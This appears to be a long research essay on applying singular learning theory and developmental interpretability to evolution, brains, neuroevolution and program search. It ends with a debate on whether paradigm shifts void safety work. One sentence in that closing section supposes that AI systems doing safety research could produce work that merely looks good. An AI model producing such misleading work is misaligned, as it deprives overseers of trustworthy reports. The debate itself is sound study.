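In an evolving population, the types of organism play the part of parameter settings, and each type's share of the population plays the part of its probability. Fitness, the average number of offspring, plays the part of the likelihood. If type i has share x_i and fitness f_i, its share after one generation of selection is

x_i′ = x_i · f_i / f̄

where f̄ is the mean fitness of the population. Biologists call this the replicator equation. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the mean fitness as the total that we divide by.

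Suppose 90% of a population is type A, with a fitness of 1, and 10% is type B, with a fitness of 1.5. The mean fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05. After one generation, A's share is 0.9/1.05 = 85.7% and B's is 0.15/1.05 = 14.3%. A Bayesian who gave two hypotheses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and saw evidence 1.5 times as likely under the second, would update to the same percentages. After ten generations, B's share is about 86%.

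Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) and Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) set out this correspondence, which lets us apply the learning coefficient λ to evolution. Suppose organisms differ in continuous traits w, and each type's fitness is exp(−K(w)) times that of the best type. After t generations of selection, each type's share is proportional to its initial share times exp(−tK(w)). A posterior after t samples has the same form, so the population's average shortfall K is about λ/t, and populations with more degenerate optima would adapt faster.

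That calculation assumes that every type is present from the start, that selection is the only force, and that the population is infinite, none of which is true of real populations.

Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, but mutation creates new types. It also moves offspring between existing types. If 1% of each type's offspring in the example mutate into the other type, B's share after one generation is 15.0% instead of 14.3%. According to Iacovacci's *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), Akyıldız's *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) showed that selection with mutation corresponds to a step in tracking a hidden state that may change between observations, not to a Bayesian update. Uncertainty about a changing state never disappears, so the steady concentration that the free energy formula describes need not occur.

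Iacovacci separates the effects of selection and mutation for asexual organisms in a constant environment. In the example, selection alone raises mean fitness by 0.0214, which is the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Mutation adds 0.0036, because more As turn into the fitter B than Bs turn into A. Only the effect of selection has a counterpart in Bayes' rule. Iacovacci prefers to describe evolution as a series of natural experiments, in which each mutant's parent serves as the control.

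Fitness can also depend on how common a type is, for instance if predators learn to spot the most common colour, whereas a likelihood doesn't depend on the prior. Shalizi therefore treats Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) makes the correspondence closer by defining fitness as the probability of the observed environment given the type, up to a factor that is the same for all types. But following the replicator equation doesn't by itself make a process a learner, since many processes in which shares grow in proportion follow it.

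### Finite populations and redundant genomes

In a finite population, chance also affects which types survive, which is called genetic drift. The population then no longer matches the replicator equation, but under some conditions drift leads to another distribution that resembles a posterior.

When mutations are rare, nearly all the organisms have the same genotype (their full set of genes) at any time. Occasionally, a mutant's descendants take over. According to *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), the long-run probability of finding the population at a genotype with fitness F is proportional to exp(2N_e·F). The effective population size N_e is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of genetic drift. It corresponds to the amount of data in singular learning theory, since differences in fitness have more effect on this probability in a larger population.

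Selection acts on an organism's traits, or phenotype, and many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. If Ω genotypes produce a phenotype with fitness F, its long-run probability is proportional to Ω·exp(2N_e·F), where N_e is the effective population size. Suppose a billion genotypes produce phenotype P and only a million produce phenotype Q, whose fitness is higher by 0.001. P is more probable until N_e reaches about 3,450, above which Q is. This resembles a Bayesian phase transition, with population size in place of dataset size.

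In Watanabe's formula, the complexity term λ log n grows with the number of samples n, because more data rule out more of the parameters around a solution. But a genome is discrete, and the number of genotypes that produce a phenotype does not depend on population size. Strictly, λ is zero, and this redundancy has the same role as the initial size of a region in the earlier sections. If many genotypes differ slightly in fitness, researchers could still count how many are within a given distance of the best fitness, but no theorem guarantees that this number follows a power law.

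*Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021) argues that environmental changes, as well as population size, contribute to the randomness, or "temperature", of evolution. This would weaken the match between N_e and the amount of data. The restriction to a population with a single genotype is less essential, because *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (2022) treats a finite population that mixes its genes as a sampler and derives a similar exponential distribution over whole populations. One of its examples switches between two regimes at a critical strength of selection.

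The best empirical support is for redundancy itself. Ard Louis, an Oxford physicist who also co-wrote Mingard and colleagues' study of SGD, has studied it with several collaborators. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) studied biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program draws from nine whole-number genes. They drew the figures for all 46,118,408 genotypes in a fixed range. Some figures came from far more genotypes than others, and these common figures tended to be simple. One reason is that the ninth gene controls how many times the drawing branches. If it is 4, the program never uses the eighth gene, which can then take any value without changing the figure.

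RNA molecules show the same bias in nature. Martin and colleagues report that biologists have catalogued 68 coarse shapes among functional RNA molecules 126 units long. All 68 are among the 96 shapes produced by the most sequences, out of about 10¹² possible shapes. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* found that some outcomes are more frequent than others in models of RNA, protein folding and self-assembling tiles.

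These results suggest that evolution, like a Bayesian learner, favours outcomes that many settings produce, but the mechanism may differ. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, found that a mutation's chance of producing a given phenotype is roughly proportional to that phenotype's share of all genotypes. Frequent phenotypes therefore appear much earlier. In simulations by Martin and colleagues, a frequent phenotype often took over the population before a fitter but rarer one appeared.

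*From genotypes to organisms* points out that the arrival of the frequent depends on limited time, so an equilibrium formula can't describe it. A posterior is more like the survival of the flattest, a related effect in which a less fit phenotype with more genotypes dominates even in the long run. The arrival of the frequent is closer to Mingard and colleagues' explanation of SGD, which relies on how easily a search finds a solution. Both kinds of evidence are about how many genotypes a phenotype has, and neither measures a learning coefficient.

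### Evolving the weights of a network

Engineers can also use mutation and selection to train a neural network, which has continuous parameters and is singular. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses the simplest such method, which adds a small random number to every weight and keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔU, the method keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔU) and otherwise undoes it.

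For small mutations, the weights provably follow gradient descent plus Gaussian noise, although the method never computes a gradient. The proof works for any architecture, and simulations show the correspondence for mutations of finite size too. The resulting equation is the Langevin equation from the discussion of SGD, with time rescaled. Its long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−βU), so with a suitable loss, a bounded region and enough time, this learner samples from a posterior.

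The theory therefore fits this method better than it fits SGD. Larsson's result about drift towards singular points requires noise that is equally strong in every direction. This method's added noise meets that condition, whereas SGD's noise can vanish where the loss is flat. But the theory fits only if the method sometimes accepts changes that raise the loss. If it never does, β is infinite and the long-run distribution is no longer an ordinary posterior. Whitelam and colleagues also note that their result covers a single network, while many evolutionary methods use populations of networks that exchange information or change their architecture.

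### Brains

In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a conversation with kave, alignment researcher Garrett Baker argues that brains, like neural networks, are singular because many settings of their parameters give the same behaviour. For example, the output of a simplified circuit might depend only on the product of the strengths of two synapses (connections between neurons).

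Baker also expects brains to learn as the theory describes. He thinks that as rewards cause small changes in a brain, it will move from simple solutions with high regret to more complex ones with lower regret. He argues that brains inspired many of the architectures that work best in machine learning, so it would be odd if the two succeeded for very different reasons. He also thinks the theory is a better candidate than the neural tangent kernel because it starts from learning systems in general rather than one idealised kind of network.

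He estimated that if the theory usefully explains neural networks, there is an 80–95% chance that it also usefully explains brains. He based this mainly on how well neural networks already predict findings in neuroscience, and said that even modest new predictions would count as useful. He also warned that people who are excited about a theory tend to apply it to everything.

kave raised a sharper difficulty. We can describe almost any system with more variables than it needs, so redundancy alone can't tell us much. Competing solutions also have to differ in degeneracy, and whether they do depends on which quantities we count as parameters. Synaptic strengths are an obvious choice, but neurons also grow new connections and change how easily they fire. Nobody has agreed on a list.

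Researchers also haven't agreed on a learning rule or likelihood for the brain. Baker says that to apply the theory, they would need to know what updates the brain, which of its parts correspond to parameters, and whether analytic functions can approximate what it computes. He planned to extend the theory to reinforcement learning first, and Elliott and colleagues have now done much of that. Their work makes regret a possible substitute for the loss, but nobody has shown that brains minimise regret.

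Elliott and colleagues cite a 2025 study of dopamine by Liebana and colleagues as a neuroscience example of learning in stages. Stages fit Baker's picture but are weak evidence for it, because gradient descent on simple linear networks also produces them without any posterior. Stronger evidence would be an estimate of λ that rises at each stage, but researchers can't define that estimate until they specify the parameters.

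### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference already describes brains in Bayesian terms. An agent has a model of how hidden causes produce its sensations, and it keeps approximate beliefs about those causes. It changes its beliefs and chooses its actions to lower a variational free energy. For given sensations, this is their negative log-probability under the model, plus the divergence from the agent's beliefs to the exact posterior.

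The free energy in active inference is a different quantity from the free energy in singular learning theory, which involves exact averaging over parameters and no approximate beliefs. There appears to be no published work that applies singular learning theory to active inference. The nearest is probably *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023), which uses the theory to improve variational inference in neural networks but doesn't involve an agent that acts.

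Applying the theory looks possible in principle, with the probabilities in the agent's model as the parameters and the probability of its sensations as the likelihood. The model is likely to be singular because it contains hidden states, as a hidden Markov model does. But the agent's beliefs are only approximate, and variational Bayes can have a different coefficient from exact inference, as it does for mixtures. The agent's actions also affect what it senses next, so its observations are not independent samples. The episode weights that Elliott and colleagues use deal with this dependence for agents that learn from rewards, but they don't address the approximation.

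## Would developmental interpretability survive a change of learning method?

Alignment researchers use singular learning theory mainly through developmental interpretability. Researchers at Timaeus, Jesse Hoogland among them, coined this term for a method with three steps:

1. Model training by SGD, which is easy to run but hard to describe in theory, as Bayesian learning, which is hard to run but easy to describe.
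2. Use singular learning theory to predict how the Bayesian learner develops and to design ways of measuring it.
3. Apply the predictions and measurements to the real training run, in order to discover stages of learning and interpret them.

Many people now use "developmental interpretability" more loosely, for any study of a model at several points in its training. That practice is older and doesn't need singular learning theory. For example, a researcher who already knows of a mechanism can look for it in copies of a model saved every thousand steps. The three-step method lets a researcher look for stages without knowing in advance what the model will learn.

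The looser practice would survive almost any change of learning method, because people can also inspect each generation of an evolutionary search or the log of a program search. To apply the three-step method to a learner other than SGD, researchers would have to show that the learner behaves roughly like a Bayesian one and that its competing solutions differ in degeneracy. They would also need measurement tools that work on whatever the learner produces along the way.

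### What the tools measure

The local learning coefficient λ measures how degenerate a solution is. It requires parameters that vary continuously, since a discrete set has no volume to shrink, and a loss with a local minimum at that solution. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, add that, strictly speaking, the loss must be a negative log-likelihood. They still applied the usual estimator to models partway through training, which are not at a minimum, and got stable results as long as they kept the samples close to the model's parameters.

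A stable estimate can still be hard to interpret. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case where the loss around a model is a straight slope. Suppose the slope is 0.2, the loss has a weight of 100 (the number of examples times the tempering factor), and a penalty keeps the samples near the model, with a spread of 0.1. The samples drift downhill, so their average loss is lower than the model's own. The estimate of λ is then −4, although a true λ can't be negative. Imai's method, which uses the variance of the loss instead of its average, gives +4. Both numbers depend on the penalty, and neither reflects curvature, because a straight slope has none.

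Noise adds to the problem, because researchers usually compute the loss on random batches. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and found that batch noise made up 77.5% of the measured variance at the 40th pass through the data. The corrected variance fell and later rose again in all five runs, but the uncorrected variance kept falling between the 40th and the 100th pass, so a researcher using it to look for stages would have missed the turning point.

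Susceptibilities measure how a learner responds to a change in its data. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. Wang and Murfet define a susceptibility as the rate at which a posterior average changes when the data distribution shifts slightly, for instance towards one kind of text. They can average any quantity that depends on the weights. A common choice is the rise in loss when one component of the network varies and the others stay fixed.

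Measuring the susceptibility doesn't require retraining the network. For a shift towards a particular piece of text, it is minus the covariance, across the posterior, between the chosen quantity and the text's loss relative to the average loss. If the quantity tends to be high in posterior samples that predict the text well, adding more of that text to the training data will raise it.

Bayesian influence functions apply the same idea to single training examples. They estimate how the loss on one example, j, would change if another example, i, counted for more in training:

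influence of i on j = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

The classical influence function, which dates from the 1970s, uses the inverse of the Hessian. A singular model's Hessian has no inverse at a typical optimum, so the classical version is undefined there, but the covariance used in the Bayesian version still exists. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two versions agree to leading order in regular models. The Bayesian method needs only one saved copy of a network and works on any architecture with computable gradients.

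### What a new learner would have to provide

The table separates requirements that belong to the concept from those that belong only to the estimators in use today.

| Requirement | Local learning coefficient | Susceptibility | Bayesian influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A likelihood or loss | Concept | Concept | Concept |
| Continuous parameters | Concept | Estimator | Estimator |
| A probability distribution over solutions | Estimator | Concept | Concept |
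| A saved solution to measure around | Concept | Estimator | Estimator |
| Gradients | Estimator | Estimator | Estimator |

None of the tools needs a series of saved checkpoints. Researchers need a series only to follow a model's development.

Only the estimators need gradients, because SGLD uses them to generate its next sample. A sampler can instead accept or reject random changes, as in the mutation method that Whitelam and colleagues analysed. This is much slower for a network with billions of weights, but it works for learners that have no gradients.

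Susceptibilities and influence functions don't need continuous parameters. Suppose a Bayesian learner has narrowed its search to two programs, P with a probability of 60% and Q with 40%. On one training example, the loss is 0.1 under P and 1.1 under Q. On a new input, it is 0.2 under P and 2.2 under Q. The covariance of the two losses is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 × 2 = 0.48, so counting the training example 10% more should lower the expected loss on the new input by about 0.048. Recomputing the posterior directly gives a fall of 0.0475, from 1 to 0.9525. The covariance calculation doesn't require a distance between P and Q, or any program halfway between them.

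The local learning coefficient is therefore the tool that carries over least well to other learning methods, although it is the most closely tied to Watanabe's theorems. Susceptibilities and influence functions would carry over to any learner that keeps a posterior or can sample from one.

### The track record in neural networks

Hoogland and colleagues tested the full three-step method on two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text. They estimated λ throughout training and placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off. Only then did they look for changes in what the model could do and how it did it:

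| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learned which token (word or part of a word) tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Developed components that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Developed components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
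| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The components from the third and fourth stages together form the induction circuit, which helps the model learn from patterns in the text it is reading. Other researchers had already discovered this circuit, so the experiment shows that λ can locate a known mechanism.

The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a straight-line rule from examples in its input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict without using the examples, and between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. Over the next two stages, which ended at step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The researchers again found no significant change in the fifth stage. Standard measures based on the Hessian didn't show clear boundaries between these stages.

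The estimated λ fell during the third stage of the language model's training and during the third and fourth stages of the other model's. The typical Bayesian transition raises λ, and Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these falls theoretically is an open problem. In both models, the curve of λ helped identify stages that the theory doesn't fully explain. Hoogland and colleagues also haven't established that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in behaviour.

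These estimates depend on how well a sampler explores the surroundings of a solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the existing guarantees for SGLD don't help, because they assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast away from the optimum. That assumption is false even for networks made of linear layers. With two layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree four. On the loss w⁴, for example, a sampler at w = 10 that moves by 0.01 times the gradient lands at −30, then at 1,050, and never returns. From w = 1, the same rule gives a harmless step of 0.04.

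Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested five samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, whose true λ is known from Aoyagi's formulas. A version of SGLD that adjusts its step size for each parameter performed best. The samplers recovered useful information about λ even in large networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland say that no current theory explains why.

Kreer and colleagues tested their influence functions by retraining image classifiers on many random subsets of the data and comparing the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. Their predictions were about as good as those of EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical method, but EK-FAC ran about five times faster on these small networks. On a language model with 14 million parameters, their method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest language models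 they tried, their method ran about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but retraining those models to check its accuracy would have taken too much computation.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that use a measurement to change what a network learns. Wang and Murfet arrange susceptibilities in a matrix χ, which relates a small change dh in the data to the resulting change dμ in their measurements of the network through dμ = χ·dh. Inverting this relation gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the network. They call the procedure patterning.

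In one experiment, Wang and Murfet used it on the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to the text that the matrix picked out made the circuit form earlier, and giving it less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it. In another, networks learned to classify strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts a string if its brackets nest properly, and another accepts it if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly because it contained no string that separated them, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one, which the second rule would wrongly accept. Wang and Murfet reweighted the examples to raise the λ of the rule they didn't want, and the share of networks that learned each rule shifted.

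The bracket experiment is the better test of the theory. Both rules had the same loss, and the prediction relied on the principle that a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower λ. By contrast, someone who knew how the induction circuit works might have guessed, without the theory, which text would encourage it.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, made a similar prediction about a transformer with 15 million parameters that learned to generate 16 by 16 grids with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. They varied how densely occupied the training grids were. When they looked only at sites that had to be occupied to complete a path, the susceptibilities suggested that the network learns more about paths from sparser grids. Networks retrained mostly on sparse grids did learn to form paths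 faster. In a second network, which simulated colliding grains, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions.

Every network in these experiments learned by gradient descent or a closely related method. The results show that the tools can be useful in step three, but not how they would perform on a different kind of learner. Elliott and colleagues' work on regret extended the method to new objectives but still used gradients.

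### The case that program search would make the tools irrelevant

The hardest test for developmental interpretability would be an AI system whose knowledge consists of programs found by discrete search. SGLD can't be applied to such a search because there is no continuous loss landscape. The search may also assign no probabilities to candidate programs, in which case susceptibilities and influence functions are undefined too.

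The tools might also be unnecessary if the new method produces programs. Researchers study a network's weights indirectly because nobody can read them, but a programmer can read a program's source code, run it on chosen inputs, and sometimes prove that it meets a specification. If a synthesised program sorts a list in twenty readable lines, estimating its learning coefficient adds little that matters for safety.

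### The case that the tools would survive

Exact programs have a λ if they belong to a singular model, such as Clift, Murfet and Troiani's noisy Turing machines. But λ can help explain which program a learner finds only if the geometry it measures affects the search. A search that tries exact programs in order of length will return the shortest one that works, even if a longer one has a much lower λ. The noisy model could then describe that program's structure without explaining why the search returned it.

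That description could still help someone understand the program. Murfet and Troiani's influence functions show which misreadings of the code lead to wrong answers on which inputs. Programmers already do something similar in mutation testing, where they alter one instruction at a time and see which tests fail. The theory also describes how several errors combine and how the structure affects a Bayesian learner's preferences. The worked examples have only a few rules, so it is unknown whether this is worth the extra computation for a real program.

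A better argument that developmental interpretability would survive is that large programs may be unreadable in practice. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read a million lines once. A search could produce a different million lines in the meantime, and someone who had read every line might still not understand how the parts interact. Code that no human wrote may also lack helpful names, comments, or any division into parts that a human would recognise.

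This restores the need for some method of finding structure, but singular learning theory would compete with the debuggers, automated tests and code analysis tools that software engineers already have, none of which requires a posterior. The theory would have an advantage for questions about learning, such as which examples led the search to include a particular routine, or which other programs it nearly selected.

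### Do networks already learn programs?

A common hypothesis among interpretability researchers is that deep learning succeeds because it is already a tractable form of program synthesis, in which training finds simple algorithms made of reusable parts. If it is right, the gap between networks and programs is smaller than it seems.

Its supporters point to networks whose algorithms people have worked out. One transformer learned to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. It placed the numbers around a circle, added their angles, and chose the answer whose angle matched the total. In an image classifier, researchers traced a car detector to simpler detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which relied on detectors for shapes and edges.

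These cases prove that networks can learn algorithms, but such clean examples are too rare to show how often this happens. Supporters reply that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running Atari games and failed to recover how it worked, although it was certainly running programs. The comparison explains how a program could go unnoticed in a network, but it isn't evidence that one is there, and it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

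The hypothesis also lacks a definition of a program inside a network. Suppose one setting of the weights uses an extra subroutine and another doesn't. We can move gradually from one to the other, and the network's behaviour changes gradually too, so there is no obvious point where the subroutine disappears. Singular learning theory might help here, because it measures the freedom the weights gain when part of a network stops affecting the output.

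Specialists in program synthesis object to the hypothesis using their field's name. For decades, "program synthesis" has meant techniques for finding programs that meet a specification, often by searching a restricted set of programs. Trying every program in turn is one of the first techniques that students learn. "Program induction" would be closer to what the hypothesis describes, since machine learning researchers already use that term for learning programs from data. One such critic also found the main claim too obvious to need a long defence, because programs are functions and all learners fit functions to data.

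Defenders of the hypothesis answer that deep learning searches an almost universal class of functions with a preference for simple solutions, as Solomonoff induction does. Polynomial regression also fits functions, but it searches a narrow class that a person chose in advance. The defenders avoid the word "induction" because it suggests predicting a sequence and fits reinforcement learning badly, and because they expect training to build programs gradually. The critic then agreed that networks probably find fairly simple solutions made of parts, though not the simplest ones. The remaining disagreement was mostly about the name and how many people already accept the idea.

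The name matters for developmental interpretability because it can make two very different learners look alike. If the hypothesis is right, researchers who use the tools are already studying learned programs, and their experience could help with other programs. But the tools work on those programs because the programs are stored in continuous weights and were found by a gradient-based learner. A program written as discrete code and found by trial and error has neither property. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to use singular learning theory on networks, but a much weaker reason to expect it to work on other program learners.

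### A posterior over probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices and may contain unknown numbers. For example, one program could draw each observation from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. Another could toss a biased coin to choose which of two normal distributions to draw from, with the bias and both means unknown. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to the programs and to the possible values of their unknown numbers.

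This learner fits the theory better than a neural network does. It is Bayesian by design, so the first of the three steps is unnecessary if its sampler works well. Each program also has its own λ. If the data come from one normal distribution with a known variance of one, the single-distribution program has a λ of 1/2 and the coin-tossing program has a λ of 3/4, as in Drton and Plummer's example. The odds in favour of the simpler program therefore grow like n^(1/4), or by a factor of about ten between 100 and a million observations. Under the BIC, which treats both programs as regular, the factor would be 10,000.

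The stages of development here are the dataset sizes at which one program overtakes another. We could track these stages with influence functions, which would identify the observations that matter most for each program. Gradients are often available for a program's unknown numbers but not for changes to its code, so the sampler has to jump between programs. It could miss good programs that it rarely proposes, just as samplers for networks can miss distant solutions. Developmental interpretability would still apply in this case, and it would no longer need its weakest assumption.

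### Enumerative search

An enumerative search tries programs in a fixed order, usually from short to long, and returns the first that fits. If the only example is that 2 becomes 4, it might return x + x. A second example, in which 3 becomes 9, rules out x + x, so the search continues to x · x. The answer changes suddenly as data arrive, as in a Bayesian phase transition, but the cause is that the new example eliminated the old answer. The search involves no tradeoff between accuracy and degeneracy and does not depend on λ.

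A stricter specification can replace some of the examples. *Program Synthesis* describes a search for a function that joins two lists, in a language whose types record the length of each list. The search only has to find a combination of operations with the required output type, and the type checker guarantees that the result meets the specification. But that guarantee covers only what the type expresses, so a function that returned a list of the right length with its elements in the wrong order would also pass. Someone would still have to read or test the code.

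The three-step method is almost no use on a pure enumerator, because nothing in the enumerator develops between one candidate and the next. It would be more useful on a mixed system such as DreamCoder, which *Program Synthesis* describes as combining symbolic programs with neural learning in a repeated cycle of "wake" and "sleep" phases. A neural network helps guide DreamCoder's search, and researchers could apply the tools to that network as to any other. They would learn why the system tries some programs before others, but would need another way to examine the finished programs.

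### Evolutionary search guided by a language model

In this kind of search, a language model proposes changes to existing programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. The language model was trained by gradient descent, so every tool of developmental interpretability applies to it. The population of programs is a second learner, which does not use gradients.

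Whether the population resembles a posterior depends on how the search accepts changes. Suppose programs A and B have the same score and the search accepts any change that doesn't lower it. If the language model rewrites A as B in 20% of its attempts but B as A in only 2%, the search will spend ten times as long at B as at A in the long run. The model's uneven rewriting rates then act like a prior that favours B. A standard correction is to accept only a tenth of the proposed changes from A to B, which would make the two programs equally common. This requires the probability of each change in both directions, which a language model can in principle supply.

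Without a known long-run distribution, we could still compute covariances across the population. They would show, for example, that programs which do well on one test tend to do badly on another. But they would no longer predict how the population would change if a test were given more weight, and that prediction is what makes an influence function useful. If a search keeps only its best program, there is no population from which to compute covariances. The tools would therefore remain useful for the language model, but using them on the programs would require a search designed for sampling.

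### A network that writes code

The three-step method applies unchanged to the training of a network that writes code. Researchers could look for the stage when the network learned to use a certain technique. They could also take the loss on one suspicious line as the quantity of interest and estimate which training documents made the network more likely to write that line.

None of this explains what the finished code does once it runs on its own. A line that is harmless in one program may be dangerous in another, and the code may fail in situations it wasn't written to handle. If most of a system's important behaviour came from code like this, developmental interpretability could help explain the network that wrote the code, but understanding the code itself would require other methods. If the code trained another network, though, the tools would apply to that network too.

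### Do paradigm shifts void earlier safety research?

These four systems could replace or supplement today's methods. Researchers disagree about how much effort to spend on safety methods that a successor might make obsolete.

Defenders of work on current systems point out that many fields advance mainly through small improvements that combine well. Better training data, optimisers and hardware have each improved AI systems without making the others useless, and medicine and computer chess have advanced in similar ways. New paradigms have at some point invalidated a lot of work in each of these fields, but it isn't obvious that this will happen in AI safety before AI systems can take over the research from humans. Developers could also keep using deep learning for a while, even if another method were more competitive, so that existing safety tools still applied.

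Critics answer that fields of this kind have only small improvements left because they have already solved their central problem. They think alignment hasn't solved its own, so progress on smaller problems within one paradigm is unlikely to carry over to the next. They doubt that a far more intelligent system would still be a differentiable neural network, or that developers would turn down a better method to preserve their safety tools. Handing the problem to AI systems doesn't remove the difficulty, because humans would need to recognise which of the AI's safety research will hold up after a change of paradigm, and research that merely looks good could be disastrous.

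Part of this disagreement is about timing. If AI systems can replace human safety researchers while deep learning still dominates, tools built for neural networks may be enough to check those systems before handing the research over to them. The tools may not be enough if another learning method replaces deep learning first, or if the handover requires understanding later systems.

*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* proposes also judging a line of research by whether it is likely to lead to better ones. One researcher in the post guesses that alignment is perhaps three paradigms away from the right one. He doesn't regard his own approach as a good paradigm yet, but values it because it may produce something closer. On this view, a method can be worth developing even if its tools don't outlast the systems they were made for.

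Developmental interpretability should survive a change of learning method fairly well. It has already moved from measuring a single number that requires continuous parameters to measuring covariances that require only a posterior. Kreer and colleagues note that statisticians used the covariance formula to analyse Bayesian models before it was applied to deep learning, so its usefulness doesn't depend on neural networks remaining dominant. More specialised knowledge, such as the sampler settings that work for transformers or the steps at which an induction circuit forms, would lose most of its value if transformers were no longer used.

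A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests asking whether a research programme's value depends on being right about many things or comes from discovering where it is wrong. Much of the value of developmental interpretability depends on one assumption, that SGD resembles Bayesian learning. But patterning can also show where that assumption fails. If a change in the data is predicted to favour one algorithm, but repeated training runs keep producing the other, then the posterior is a poor guide to training in that case, provided that researchers can rule out a sampling error.
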